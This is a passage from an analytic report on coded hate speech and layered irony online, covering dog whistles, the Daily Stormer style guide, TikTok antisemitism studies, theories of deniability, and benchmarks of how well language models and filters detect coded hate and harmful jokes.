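A model that has not learned a code takes it literally. On some French forums, people sarcastically write "Swedes" to mean people of North African or Middle Eastern descent. *ToxiFrench* (2025) reports that GPT-4o mini explained a comment about "teachers and Swedes" as a comparison of prices. It adds that a human annotator unfamiliar with the code would probably make the same mistake.

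Mendelsohn and colleagues also tested Google's Perspective API, a widely used filter that estimates how likely readers are to find a text toxic. They took 237 hateful sentences with the target left blank and filled in a group's ordinary name, a slur or a dog whistle. On average, the filter gave the dog-whistle versions much lower toxicity scores than the versions with the ordinary name. Slurs also scored below the ordinary names, so the filter was partly failing to recognise which words referred to a group. The sentences were artificial, and people who use a code to avoid notice are unlikely to put it in an openly hateful sentence.

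### Telling coded uses from ordinary ones

A moderator also has to decide whether each use of a term is coded. "Soy" can be an insult for a man seen as weak and effeminate, but the word usually refers to the bean.

Kruk and colleagues tested four models on 100 passages from Reddit and the US Congress. Half contained a dog whistle, a quarter used a term from the glossary innocently, and a quarter contained no such term. The models had to decide whether a dog whistle was present, pick it out and explain it. Sixty-two crowdworkers did the same task, choosing terms and definitions from a list. The table gives the percentage correct for the crowdworkers and two of the models.

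| Judge | Present or not | Picked out | Explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 67 | 49 | 47 |
| GPT-4 | 85 | 60 | 55 |
| GPT-4, with examples | 87 | 71 | 67 |
| Gemini | 81 | 70 | 67 |
| Gemini, with examples | 87 | 76 | 74 |

The models recognised dog whistles better than the crowdworkers, who were members of the public rather than experts on extremism. But all the models were better at detecting a dog whistle than at explaining it. Sometimes a model correctly reported that a passage contained one but pointed to other provocative words.

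The researchers then made the task easier. They gave the model a term and its coded meaning, and asked which of about ten passages used the term that way. They repeated the question several times and kept only the answers that did not change. With this filter, GPT-4 was right about up to 96 percent of the passages it labelled as coded, but it missed more coded uses.

Kruk and colleagues used GPT-4 to search about 100,000 passages that contained a term from a glossary of dog whistles, and it labelled 16,550 as coded. The researchers checked 400 of those by hand and agreed with 85 percent, or 89 percent if they included terms used as dog whistles with a different meaning from the glossary's. Most of the remaining errors were passages that referred to the coded meaning without endorsing it. For example, Representative Cynthia McKinney warned in 2001 that the American campaign against terrorism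 might become a war against Islam, and GPT-4 labelled her words a dog whistle against Muslims.

Some labels that the researchers accepted are debatable too. Their example of an intentional dog whistle is a 2003 speech in which Senator Robert Byrd warned of terrorists waiting to cripple the American economy. The quoted sentence does not mention Muslims, and Byrd may have meant only terrorists. If experts can disagree about such cases, the 85 percent figure is uncertain.

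Newer models have replaced all of these. Firoozfar and colleagues tested three 2026 models on 2,000 TikTok captions and Bluesky posts. About 45 percent of the posts contained coded wording, much of it unrelated to hate, so a program that always answered "not coded" would have scored about 55 percent. GPT-5.4 classified 78.5 percent of the posts correctly, DeepSeek V4 79.8 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 82.2 percent.

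With an added description of the ways people encode meaning, GPT-5.4 improved to 84.3 percent, while the other two models gained 3 points or less. GPT-5.4 also picked out 62 percent of the coded expressions, up from 48 percent, but the share of its picks that were correct fell from 79 to 71 percent. These results can't be compared directly with GPT-4's because the posts and the task were different, but they show that recognising coded language in short posts was still difficult for strong models in 2026.

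### Finding codes that nobody has listed

*Silent Signals* started from known codes, while *Making FETCH! Happen* (Sasse, Aguirre and colleagues, 2024) tested whether software could discover new ones. The researchers gave each system a fifth of the known codes that appeared in a collection of posts and asked it to find the rest. The collections were the Reddit posts from *Silent Signals*, about 300,000 posts from the far-right network Gab, and 7 million tweets, of which 1 million contained a listed term.

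They scored the results with a measure that counts precision (P) more heavily than recall (R), because a person would have to check every suggestion:

F₀.₅ = 1.25PR / (0.25P + R)

Older methods, which mostly look for words used in similar contexts to known codes, never scored above 6 out of 100. The researchers' system, EarShot, finds the posts closest in meaning to those with known codes. It then either prompts a language model to name the dog whistles in them or filters the posts and extracts keywords. Its best scores were 23 on Reddit, 6 on Gab and 5 on Twitter. All the Reddit posts tested supposedly contained a code.

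High recall isn't enough if most suggestions are wrong. In the Twitter results, one version of EarShot, using the small model Llama 3.1 8B, found 60 percent of the hidden codes, but fewer than 1 in 100 of its suggestions were correct. A reviewer would have to reject about a hundred ordinary expressions for each real code found.

A genuine new code counts as an error if the glossary lacks it, so the true precision may be somewhat higher. But the glossary might have been in the models' training data, in which case they were recalling codes rather than discovering them. The language models were small ones from 2023 and 2024, so these scores are also out of date.

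De Kock and colleagues had more success with a narrower task. They showed models 3,050 candidate words from each forum and asked which belonged to the group's own language. Llama 3.3 reached an F1 of 80 for Incels and 64 for Stormfront. But a statistical search had already picked out the candidates, and the instructions named the forum and its ideology, so the model only had to confirm suspected terms, which is much easier than finding them itself.

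### Codes in pictures

None of the systems tested in the FETCH study found the emoji codes, such as the OK sign and a glass of milk. Sasse and colleagues attribute this to the way language models split emoji into smaller units. GPT-3 showed a similar weakness in 2023, when Mendelsohn and colleagues asked it to list dog whistles. It named 45 percent of those in their glossary, but the only symbol among them was the triple parentheses that antisemites put around Jewish names.

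Vision-language models can process a meme's picture directly, but they may miss what it implies. In *FBHM*, Bhaskar, Rizwan and colleagues (2026) built 5,000 memes from 500 originals, changing only the target so that each original had versions attacking or mentioning ten different groups. The memes cover 25 techniques, including visual metaphor and disguised wording, so they test indirect hate in general and codes only in part.

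Without special training, a model with eight billion parameters got a macro-F1 of 46 to 47. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for hateful and harmless memes, and flipping a coin would give about 49. Models that the researchers had trained on the Hateful Memes dataset also fell to nearly chance level. A method that adjusts the model's internal signals, using 500 of the new memes as examples, raised the score to between 72 and 75. This improvement may not carry over fully to memes by other people, because the same four researchers made both the examples and the test memes.

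Visual codes might extend beyond distinct symbols. *Visual Dogwhistles in Social Media Narratives* (Ganslmeier, 2026) describes an archive of more than 50,000 TikTok videos and images, collected over five years from far-right accounts and related communities. The project looks for coded messages in typefaces, editing styles, sound and body language as well as emoji. An editing style is much harder for a moderator to look up than a numeric code.

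### Why a list of codes fails in both directions

The simplest defence, removing every post that contains a term from a list of known codes, would mostly remove innocent posts. The ADL's guide includes "every single time", which antisemites use to suggest that Jews are behind every bad event, but which other people use in ordinary complaints about things like printers and trains. The ADL warns that the listed terms should not count as hate without a clear extremist connection.

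In the *Silent Signals* data, GPT-4 labelled only about one in six passages containing a listed term as coded. The cautious method missed some coded uses, so the real share was probably higher. But the Reddit passages came from 45 controversial forums, where coded uses are presumably more common than on an ordinary platform. Meta's Oversight Board has also considered how the company should treat symbols with both innocent and hateful uses.

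The same list would miss hate because new codes can appear quickly. In December 2023 Grzegorz Braun, a far-right Polish politician, used a fire extinguisher to put out Hanukkah candles in the country's parliament. According to the ADL, extremists almost immediately began using the fire extinguisher emoji as a symbol of fighting Jews. Existing codes can also acquire new targets. Kruk and colleagues found Reddit users applying "terrorists" to liberals, although the glossary listed it only as a code against Muslims.

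Exposure can also make an entry in a list of dog whistles obsolete. Mendelsohn and colleagues traced mentions of Willie Horton in congressional speeches. In 1988 the politicians who named him were very conservative on average, but the average soon moved left, presumably because critics of the advertisement about him had begun mentioning him. A list that still included his name as a racist signal would flag people who were objecting to that use of it.

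Other codes stay in use after they are exposed. The number 88 stands for "Heil Hitler", because H is the eighth letter of the alphabet. This has been public knowledge for decades, yet The Algemeiner still listed 88 among current codes in 2026. Saul's distinction between covert and overt dog whistles helps to explain why some codes survive exposure and others do not. A covert dog whistle depends on its audience not noticing it, so exposure can ruin it. Insiders can still use an overt one to identify themselves to each other, and its innocent uses still provide an excuse.

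A list of codes is more useful for choosing which posts to look at closely than for deciding which to delete. An entry could give the coded meaning, the ordinary meaning and real posts that show each use. GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 both did much better when given this kind of information. Somebody still has to notice a new code before it can go on the list. Mendelsohn and colleagues point out that insiders have little reason to help, because explaining a code to outsiders makes it less useful.

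## Layered irony and jokes that are also meant

A moderator who has decoded a meme may still not know whether the poster meant it. People use Nazi codes to make fun of Nazis, and the result can look exactly like something a Nazi would post. Some extremists have taken advantage of this.

### Irony, satire and parody

Irony means saying one thing and meaning another, in a way the audience should notice. Someone who says "lovely weather" during a storm isn't lying, because the listener can see the rain. Satire uses humour and exaggeration to criticise its target. *Dogwhistles, Discrimination, Humour and the Law* (Young, 2025), a study of how courts and platforms handle hateful jokes, quotes the European Court of Human Rights' description of satire as social commentary that "naturally aims to provoke and agitate". Parody imitates a recognisable work. The European Union's Court of Justice requires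 a parody to evoke the original, differ noticeably from it and express humour or mockery.

Young points out that irony can mock either a vulnerable group or the prejudice against it. A comedian who says in a bigot's voice that foreigners have ruined the country may be ridiculing foreigners or bigots, and the audience has to work out which.

Layered irony is humor designed so that the audience cannot tell, or can choose, whether hateful content is being mocked or is sincere. A speaker using ordinary irony, by contrast, wants the audience to recognize the intended meaning. Layered irony is older than memes. The literary critic Gary Saul Morson used "metaparody" for texts in which each of two voices could be making fun of the other, so that readers go back and forth without settling on an interpretation. A novelist may simply enjoy keeping readers unsure, but the uncertainty in a hateful meme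 also gives the poster an excuse.

### One road sign, three readings

VOX-Pol describes a TikTok post showing a road sign with the distances to Auschwitz, Valhalla and Agartha, alongside the number 271. Valhalla is the hall of dead warriors in Norse myth, and Agartha is a mythical Aryan civilisation inside a hollow earth. The number 271 is the code for Holocaust denial described earlier. In *Antisemitismus*, a report in the German Jewish newspaper Jüdische Allgemeine, Stork (2026) writes that the number comes from a real document that lists 271,000 death certificates of concentration camp prisoners. VOX-Pol notes that the document covers only some of the camps, so it was never a count of the Jewish dead.

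The sign could be sincere. Its maker may admire the Nazis, believe that historians have inflated the number of victims, and enjoy listing a death camp beside two legendary homes for white heroes. A sincere maker would share the attitude behind the hollow earth story without necessarily believing the story itself.

The meme could also be meant to mock people who think that way. Putting Holocaust denial next to belief in a kingdom inside the planet might imply that both are equally foolish.

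The maker could also be sincere and expect outsiders to take the sign as mockery. The hollow earth is useful here because it is so silly that anyone who objects to the sign seems to have missed a joke, while people who share the maker's views still enjoy the reference to 271. Or a teenager may have copied a strange picture because it was popular, without having any view about it.

As with the Brandenburg video, only evidence from outside the picture could show which reading is right. Meta's satire exception could apply only if the sign is mockery, and even then the case for applying it would be weak, because nothing on the sign clearly criticises Holocaust denial.

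### Poe's law

The best-known statement of this problem came from a 2005 argument about creationism on a Christian web forum. A member named Nathan Poe wrote that any parody of a creationist would fool somebody unless it included a winking smiley or some other obvious sign of humor. This became known as Poe's law, and people now apply it to extreme views of every kind.

Poe's law is an adage rather than a scientific law, and Poe was partly repeating old advice about labelling sarcasm online. It requires only that some readers mistake parody for sincerity, but in a large audience that can be a lot of people. If 100,000 people see a parody and 2 percent take it seriously, it has misled 2,000 people.

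Poe was concerned with jokes that people mistake for sincere statements. In layered irony, an extremist can post something sincere and let people assume it is a joke, because internet users know that an outrageous post may be a parody. Poe's remedy of adding a smiley to jokes doesn't help here, because an extremist can also add one to a sincere post.

### The Daily Stormer's instructions to its writers

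The clearest evidence that extremists have sought this confusion is a 17-page style guide for The Daily Stormer, an American neo-Nazi website that Andrew Anglin founded in 2013. A system administrator for the site shared the guide in a chat channel while recruiting writers, and HuffPost made it public in 2017 in *This Is The Daily Stormer's Playbook*. Much of the guide covers grammar, formatting and spelling, but it also covers humor. Salon (2017) quotes Anglin's instruction that readers who were not yet converts "should not be able to tell if we are joking or not". According to HuffPost, Anglin also admitted in the guide that the irony was a ploy and that he really wanted to murder Jews.

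Anglin planned to use humor to create doubt about whether the writers were serious. He also wanted it to make the site enjoyable, because he thought most people were uncomfortable with open, raging hatred. Salon's excerpts describe a reader who comes for "the naughty humor" and gradually accepts the ideology after reading the same points repeatedly. Anglin compared putting the message into familiar memes to adding cherry flavor to children's medicine.

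This second purpose doesn't depend on fooling anyone, since a reader can recognise a joke as racist, laugh and still return the next day. The philosopher Ted Cohen argued in a 1999 book that jokes create intimacy because the teller and the listener rely on the same unspoken knowledge and share a reaction. That bond is pleasant whatever the joke is about, which may help explain why coded jokes attract people who would ignore a pamphlet.

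The guide is strong evidence of intent because Anglin was instructing contributors rather than defending himself in public. But he might have exaggerated his own cunning, and the guide can't show that the plan worked. It also doesn't support HuffPost's broader conclusion that when people on the far right seem not to mean such things, "they always, always do." The guide covers only the writers of one website, and many people who share a meme have never heard of Anglin.

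Researchers have described similar tactics elsewhere. Young cites a 2021 report for the European Commission on how the far right uses humor to lower people's resistance to discriminatory and violent content. *Kalkulierte Ambivalenz im digitalen Raum* (Leutgeb, Doppllinger and Zuliani, 2026) treats "calculated ambivalence" as a rhetorical strategy for shifting the limits of what people can say in public. An outside analyst's interpretation is weaker evidence of intent than Anglin's own instructions, but it covers far more of the material.

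A poster's intentions can also change over time. "Irony poisoning" is an informal name for losing track of which of one's beliefs are ironic. In 2018 The New York Times applied the term to a German man who had exchanged racist memes and Nazi greetings online and then tried to set fire to a house sheltering refugees. This case doesn't show that the jokes changed him, since he may have held those views from the start. But "I was only joking" could be true of a person's early posts and no longer true of later ones.

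### Explicit and ambiguous antisemitism on TikTok

The road sign comes from a study of TikTok by Wyn Brodersen, Michael Schmidt and Maik Fielitz, which Brodersen and Fielitz summarised for VOX-Pol. The researchers used 34 hashtags to collect 20,965 posts from January 2025 to February 2026. All were in German or English, had more than 500 views and came from accounts registered in North America, Europe, North Africa or the Middle East. The researchers then classified a weighted random sample of 2,446 posts by hand.

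About 3 percent of these posts (roughly 70) were explicitly antisemitic, meaning that they plainly degraded or stereotyped Jews. Another 19 percent (roughly 460) were ambiguous, with allusions, puns or number codes that allowed an antisemitic interpretation without stating it. A filter that caught only the explicit posts would therefore miss most of the possible antisemitism.

Agartha was the most prominent hashtag in the collection and had dominated it since autumn 2025. The story of this underground kingdom combines ideas from theosophy, a nineteenth-century occult movement, with a magical energy from an 1871 science-fiction novel and the Nazi mysticism that borrowed from both. The videos show SS uniforms and Nazi flying saucers, usually as a joke. Stork reports that the hashtag often appears with "Down Under", a 1980s hit by the Australian band Men at Work, presumably as a pun on the kingdom's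 location.

Brodersen and Fielitz argue that irony is the "engine" of this trend rather than a disguise for its ideology. People enjoy inventing ever more absurd versions that outsiders can't understand. Anglin, by contrast, planned to use humor to deliver a message he had already chosen. If Brodersen and Fielitz are right, many people who make Agartha jokes mainly want to join in. But the researchers classified posts, not their posters' beliefs, so we can't tell from the study how many people meant what they posted. Not every Agartha post is openly antisemitic, either.

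Ambiguous posts also tended to reach more people. A quarter of them had more than 27,000 views, while a quarter of the explicit posts had more than about 16,500. The median explicit post had about 1,800. A few posts had millions of views, including one showing another road sign.

VOX-Pol presents this as ambiguity outperforming explicitness, but ambiguity may not be the cause. TikTok's recommendations favour posts that resemble something already popular, and many of the ambiguous posts belonged to a popular trend. TikTok may also have removed the most successful explicit posts before the researchers could collect them. If so, ambiguity still helped, but by keeping posts online rather than making them more appealing. Outsiders can't check this because TikTok's public records of removals don't identify the posts. With only about 70 explicit posts, a handful of popular ones could also change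 the comparison.

The researchers call hashtags "a keyhole, not a window". Their collection lacks posts with other hashtags or none, and a list drawn largely from earlier research will tend to miss new codes. They also chose hashtags with a likely connection to antisemitism, so it is probably far more common in the sample than on TikTok as a whole. The 3 and 19 percent are shares of this sample and don't measure how common antisemitism is on the platform.

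Another approach is to record what TikTok recommends. For *Amplifying Antisemitism* (2026), a British study, analysts set up ten TikTok profiles posing as 15-year-olds with different interests. They browsed by hand for an hour and a half, then had a bot engage with videos for 14 days, which produced more than 5,500 recommendations. This is better evidence of what a teenager would see than the hashtag study provides. However, the analysts used keywords to find the 259 videos they reviewed for antisemitism, and keywords can miss a joke whose meaning is in the picture, so *Amplifying Antisemitism* is probably worse than the hashtag study at finding coded memes.

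### Whether disparaging jokes make prejudice more acceptable

Even if most people who share the road sign are only joking, their jokes could still do harm by making prejudice seem normal. In 2004, the psychologists Thomas Ford and Mark Ferguson proposed a mechanism for this, called prejudiced norm theory. A joke signals that its subject is not serious. If listeners accept that signal, they stop criticising the content, and the joke suggests to them that the group accepts prejudice. Listeners who were already prejudiced then feel freer to act on their prejudice. The theory does not predict that a joke will make an unprejudiced person prejudiced.

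Ford and three colleagues tested the idea in 2008. In one experiment, men read sexist jokes, harmless jokes or sexist statements that were not jokes, then decided how much they would give to a women's organisation. Men with more hostile attitudes towards women offered less, but only after reading the sexist jokes. In a second experiment, participants watched comedy sketches and then divided budget cuts among student groups. After sexist sketches, the men with more hostile attitudes took more from the women's group. They also tended to think the other participants would approve, the change in norms that the theory predicts.

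The target of the joke also seems to matter. In 2014 Ford and other colleagues reported that jokes about Muslims and gay people released prejudice in this way, but jokes about terrorists and racists did not. They reasoned that people already feel free to condemn terrorists and racists, so there is no norm for a joke to loosen.

In 1999 James Olson, Gregory Maio and Karen Hobden reported three experiments in which hearing or reading disparaging jokes had almost no effect on people's stereotypes of the targets or attitudes toward them. This doesn't directly contradict Ford, because Olson and colleagues measured what people thought of a group rather than what they felt free to do to it. The results do count against the simpler idea that people absorb prejudice from every joke they hear.

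Ford's experiments measured behavior shortly after people encountered a few jokes, so they are limited evidence about the effects of months of scrolling. They also used jokes whose target was obvious. Somebody who doesn't know what 271 means can't take the road sign as permission to deny the Holocaust. If the theory applies to coded memes, it should apply mostly to viewers who understand them.

### How well models detect harmful jokes

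In *Harm or Humor*, Sharshar, Elgendy and colleagues (2026) cite Ford's work to explain why harmful jokes matter. Their benchmark contains 3,000 text jokes, about 6,000 memes and 1,200 short videos in English and Arabic, including some videos that need no language. Seven volunteers labelled every item as safe or harmful, and a majority vote decided each label. The benchmark divides harmful jokes into explicit ones, whose toxicity is obvious, and implicit ones, which a viewer has to work out.

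The table gives percentages for the English jokes. The percentages of safe jokes wrongly flagged are calculated from the published accuracy scores and the number of jokes in each category.

| Model | Explicit memes caught | Implicit memes caught | Safe memes flagged | Implicit text jokes caught | Safe text jokes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 88.5 | 49.7 | 14 | 87.9 | 8 |
| GPT-4o | 80.5 | 45.1 | 12 | 78.7 | 5 |
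| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.2 | 33.7 | 8 | 76.4 | 4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.3 | 10.5 | 2 | 65.3 | 1 |

GPT-5.2 caught nearly all the explicit memes but only half of the implicit ones, although it caught 87.9 percent of the implicit text jokes. The gap between implicit memes and implicit text jokes may not be due to the pictures, because the researchers asked different questions about each. For text, they asked whether a joke contained anything sensitive, offensive, inappropriate or harmful. For memes, they asked about a narrower list that included hate, harassment, graphic violence, sexual content and an intent to demean. A grim joke about an illness could easily be "sensitive" without fitting any category on the meme list. The memes and text jokes also came from different collections, so they may not have been equally difficult.

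The different questions probably don't explain the whole gap. A narrower definition of harm should make a model flag fewer safe jokes, yet GPT-5.2 flagged 14 percent of the safe memes and 8 percent of the safe text jokes. It also missed harmful memes more often than harmful text jokes. Researchers could measure how much the pictures contributed by giving a model the same joke as text and as a meme, with the same question each time.

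Gemini 3 Pro is newer than Gemini 2.5 Pro but caught less than a third as many implicit memes. It also flagged far fewer safe ones. Sharshar and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro often interpreted harmful jokes as benign humor, so part of the difference comes from a higher threshold for calling a joke harmful. Newer models have since replaced all four models.

GPT-5.2 caught 42.0 percent of the implicit harm in Arabic memes and only 47.4 percent of the explicit harm. Sharshar and colleagues suggest that models often failed to read the Arabic text in the image or to understand the dialect, which would have kept them from interpreting the joke.

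GPT-5 Pro had the highest overall score on the videos, catching 73.8 percent of the explicit harm and 61.2 percent of the implicit harm. But it received only the frames, without sound, so it couldn't have detected a song such as "Down Under".

### A broad definition of harm

These scores also depend on what the annotators counted as harmful, and *Harm or Humor* gives two rules for this. Under the first, a joke is harmful if it uses a sensitive theme to demean or target a person. Under the second, a joke is harmful if it includes sexual, violent, racial, religious, historical or disability-related themes "capable of causing discomfort", and safe only if it contains none of them. A joke that touches a sensitive subject without attacking anyone is therefore harmful under the second rule but not the first.

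The published examples suggest that the annotators sometimes followed the broader rule. They labelled a pun about a penis having its ups and downs as explicitly harmful because of the innuendo. They also labelled as implicitly harmful a joke in which crossing human and goat DNA gets you thrown out of the zoo, because it hints at bestiality. GPT-5.2 called both harmless on the grounds that neither targets a group. Under the narrower rule it was right, but the benchmark counts both answers as missed harm. (It doesn't seem to have understood the goat joke, which it explained as innocent wordplay.)

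GPT-5.2 made the opposite mistake with the joke "What do fat computers eat? Megabytes." It flagged the joke for body shaming, while the annotators considered it a harmless pun.

The 49.7 percent is therefore not GPT-5.2's recall for hateful memes. The half it missed may include vicious racist jokes, mild sexual puns and much in between. The benchmark doesn't label the type of harm, so nobody can separate them without going through the memes again. Sharshar and colleagues acknowledge that in some cases the model interpreted the joke correctly but applied a more permissive standard than the annotators.

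The annotators' agreement on the memes, corrected for chance, was unusually high at 0.84, compared with 0.68 for the Hateful Memes dataset. The broader rule may partly explain this, since it is easier to agree that a meme mentions religion than that it attacks believers. Their shared background may also have helped, since all seven were native Arabic speakers and five lived in the Middle East or North Africa. Most of the English memes came from Reddit, and people outside that region might find different jokes uncomfortable.

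The broader rule is especially unsuitable for irony. It would count a joke at the expense of racists as harmful because the joke has a racial theme, and one ridiculing Holocaust deniers as harmful because it has a historical theme. The montage comparing Putin to Hitler would also count as harmful. The road sign to Agartha would get the same label whether its maker was a neo-Nazi or was mocking neo-Nazis, so a model could label it correctly without identifying the joke's target.

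## Deniability and what an innocent explanation is worth

The Brandenburg politician said she had not recognised the codes, and the maker of the Agartha road sign could say it was a joke. Such answers depend on deniability, a speaker's ability to disown a meaning that the audience has understood. Psychologists and philosophers have mostly studied deniability in conversation, using bribes, threats and insults as examples, but much of their work applies to memes.

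### Why people hint

*Rationales for Indirect Speech* (Lee and Pinker, 2010) starts with a driver stopped for speeding who would like to bribe the police officer but doesn't know whether the officer is honest. Suppose, for illustration, that the bribe costs $50, the ticket $200 and an arrest for bribery $1,000, and that half of all officers are honest. An open offer then costs the driver $525 on average, more than the ticket. A hint about settling the matter on the spot costs only $125 on average, because a corrupt officer understands it and takes the $50, while an honest one, who couldn't prove bribery in court, just writes the ticket.

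A hint can be the driver's best choice only if corrupt and honest officers need different degrees of certainty before they act. Lee and Pinker suppose that a corrupt officer takes the money when 80 percent sure that the driver is offering a bribe, while an honest one makes an arrest only when 99 percent sure. The driver therefore wants to leave the officer between 80 and 99 percent sure.

In a small test of this idea, 23 Harvard students judged how officers would respond to four wordings of a bribe. For the three less direct wordings, the students tended to think a corrupt officer was more likely to accept the bribe than an honest officer was to make an arrest. This is evidence of what people expect when they hint, though not of how police officers behave.

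The audience of a coded meme divides in a similar way. Insiders lose nothing by laughing at a joke they are only fairly sure they understand. A moderator who removes a post may have to justify the decision, so a meme that is clear enough for insiders can still be too ambiguous for a moderator to remove.

A speaker who wants deniability has a selfish reason to withdraw a meaning from hostile listeners while leaving it in place for friendly ones. Deniability involves more than being able to take back an implication. For example, someone who says "Some men are chauvinists" suggests that some are not, but can add "indeed, all are" without contradiction, and every listener hears the same correction.

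People also hint when nobody present has any doubt about what they mean. Lee and Pinker suggest that this is partly because direct words are easy to repeat. Someone who hears a bribe offered openly can report it to a third person, who will understand it the same way. A hint is harder to pass on because its meaning depends on the tone, the setting and what the speakers know about each other. A denial may therefore work on outsiders, as moderators often are, even if it fools nobody who was there.

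### When a denial is reasonable

In *Just saying, just kidding*, the philosopher Elisabeth Camp describes two common denials. Speakers who hinted at something can claim they were "just saying" the harmless literal words. If the literal words are themselves objectionable, they can claim they were "just kidding".

According to Camp, a speaker keeps plausible deniability as long as the remark has another reasonable interpretation. Listeners must be able to reach that interpretation from the words and the conversation, and it must make the remark a sensible thing to say. In an earlier essay, on the Blog of the APA's *Philosophy in the Contemporary World* (2017), Camp warned that if even the remotest reinterpretation were enough for deniability, insinuation would be a "get out of jail free" card.

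The caption of the Brandenburg video does badly on this test. It suggests that an Austrian painter was right about elites drinking children's blood, and it is hard to think of anyone other than Hitler it could mean. The reference to him is therefore not plausibly deniable, although the politician could still say that she had missed it.

Young describes a British libel case that raised a similar question. In 2012 the media were speculating about which senior politician had abused children, and rumours falsely identified Lord McAlpine. Sally Bercow, a well-known public figure, asked on Twitter why he was trending and added the words "innocent face" between asterisks, like a stage direction. She said the question was neutral. The High Court found it "insincere and ironic", and therefore defamatory. Someone unaware of the news might have taken the question as neutral, but many of her readers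 had seen the coverage.

The accuser can also be unreasonable. In another English case, *Erlam v Rahman*, the judge rejected a claim that a political opponent's statement contained a racist code, finding that the statement was innocent and that the coded racism existed only in the accuser's mind.

Some denials succeed even though they are hard to believe. In *Non-Epistemic Deniability*, the philosopher Sam Berstler discusses an example adapted from Camp, in which a white estate agent tells a Black couple that they might be more comfortable in a historically Black town nearby. When the husband asks whether this is because they are Black, she says that has nothing to do with it. He doesn't believe her. But according to the philosophers Alexander Dinges and Julia Zakkou, she has deniability if her denial leaves him not knowing what she meant, because he then lacks adequate grounds to act against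 her.

Berstler argues that deniability can survive even when everyone knows what a hint means. Colleagues may have an unspoken agreement to insult each other only through hints, so that replying openly to one breaks the rules. In MIT News' *Why bother with plausible deniability?*, Berstler compares this to a Cold War proxy battle, which lets enemies fight without risking a larger conflict.

Moderators have no such agreement with posters, but a platform's written rules can have the same effect. Berstler gives a legal example, in which a lawyer asked Bronston, an American businessman, under oath whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. Bronston replied that his company had had one for about six months, which was true but concealed that he had had one too. In 1973 the US Supreme Court held that a misleading answer is not perjury if it is literally true. Similarly, a platform that banned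 only explicit attacks would have to allow a coded one even if every moderator understood it. TikTok avoids this by banning coded messages.

### Figleaves

A dog whistle conceals a hateful meaning, but people can also excuse a remark whose content is explicit. Saul (2017), in *Racial Figleaves, the Shifting Boundaries of the Permissible*, calls such an excuse a figleaf, an additional remark that gives cover to one that listeners would otherwise recognise as racist. The best-known example is "I'm not a racist, but", and another is the claim to have Black friends. A speaker can offer a figleaf along with the remark or much later, so an explanation in an appeal can be a figleaf too.

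A figleaf can work just by leaving listeners unsure whether the speaker is prejudiced, because they then feel less obliged to object. On Oxford University Press's blog, Saul adds that many white people have a very narrow idea of a racist, modeled on a hooded Klansman. Someone with that idea will think that a person with a Black friend cannot be racist.

Saul's larger worry is that figleaves change what people consider acceptable. If listeners accept the excuse often enough, they come to regard the remark as something a non-racist might say, and eventually people make the remark without the excuse. Saul supports this with examples from Donald Trump's first presidential campaign rather than measurements, so it remains a hypothesis. If it is right, accepting a weak excuse for one meme makes the next meme easier to defend.

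Saul defines figleaves by their effect, not by the speaker's intention. Some people sincerely say "I'm not a racist, but" before any comment that touches on race, however harmless. A moderator can therefore recognise an explanation as a figleaf without calling the poster a liar.

### Five things a poster may deny

Innocent glosses differ in what the poster denies, which affects both what a moderator can check and whether the answer matters.

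Some posters, like the Brandenburg politician, deny knowing the code. This denial doesn't make the post harmless, and it is less believable if the poster has used the code before in a way that shows they understood it.

Others say they were joking. A joke can still attack people, so the moderator needs to know whom it ridicules. Young describes a speech in which the French politician Jean-Marie Le Pen used the verb *voler*, which means both "to fly" and "to steal", to describe what he said Roma people do naturally. After a French court fined him, he argued on appeal that the remark could mean that Roma move around. He later complained to the European Court of Human Rights that the courts had denied him "a few notes of humour". These defences are hard to reconcile, because the remark is a pun only if listeners also think of stealing. The European court rejected his complaint in 2017.

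A poster may also deny who the target is, for example by saying that a meme about "elites" is not about Jews. The moderator can check whether the meme's details fit the target the poster claims. A complaint about bankers' bonuses fits an economic elite, while a reference to children's blood points to the blood libel, the old myth that Jews murder children for their blood.

Someone who shares hateful material may deny endorsing it and say they were quoting or exposing it. Journalists and campaigners often quote such material in good faith, and their posts usually include some criticism or explanation. But quotation can also be a figleaf. Saul cites the American broadcaster Glenn Beck, who told a Muslim congressman that he felt like saying "prove to me that you are not working with our enemies." Beck added that he was not accusing the congressman, but he was quoting only himself, so the audience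 still heard the suspicion.

Finally, posters may say they belong to the group that a meme seems to attack, or have friends in it. Membership can matter, as it does with reclaimed slurs, but it doesn't make an attack harmless, since people can be prejudiced against their own group. Having friends in the group is a weaker defense. Moderators usually can't verify somebody's religion or ethnicity, and asking for proof would be intrusive.

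### The argument from the speaker's authority

People normally let others explain what they meant. The case for accepting an innocent gloss builds on this habit:

1. What a post means depends on what its author intended.
2. Authors know their own intentions better than anybody else does.
3. The author's account should therefore settle what the post means.

The claim about intention is true in one sense. Philosophers who follow Paul Grice hold that what a speaker means depends on what the speaker intends listeners to recognise. But a platform also needs to know what a post communicates to the people who see it, and the author's private thoughts don't determine that.

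Camp shows that American courts have often judged threats by how a reasonable audience would understand them in context. In 1969 the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a draft protester who said that if the army made him carry a rifle, the first man he wanted in his sights was President Johnson. The Court treated this as political exaggeration because the statement was conditional, he made it at a rally, and the crowd laughed.

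In a later case, anti-abortion activists distributed posters naming doctors, with the names of murdered doctors crossed out. None of the posters contained an explicit threat, but other people had recently killed doctors who performed abortions, and posters in this format had come to signal a death threat. A federal appeals court held the activists liable. In both cases the judges looked at the setting and the audience instead of relying on the speakers' stated intentions.

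Judging a coded meme is difficult because someone must decide which audience to consider. A reasonable viewer who has never heard of 271 sees only a strange road sign. In a case about threatening letters to President Clinton, a court excluded the testimony of Secret Service agents so that jurors would judge the letters as average people would. The same approach would excuse almost every coded meme, because average people don't know the codes.

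Camp's own standard is a reasonable and "suitably informed" audience, which works better for codes. A moderator could ask whether someone who knows both meanings would find the coded one more likely in that setting. That person must still treat the ordinary meaning as a real possibility, or experts in extremism will start to see codes in innocent uses of numbers, such as house numbers.

The claim that authors know their own intentions best is strongest for simple questions. The Brandenburg politician, for example, is in the best position to know whether she recognised the juice box. The claim is weaker for attitudes. Saul points out that people find it hard to know their own racial attitudes, partly because most do not want to think of themselves as racist. Someone may sincerely report that a joke had nothing to do with prejudice and still be wrong. A person who only shared a meme may also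 know nothing about what its maker intended.

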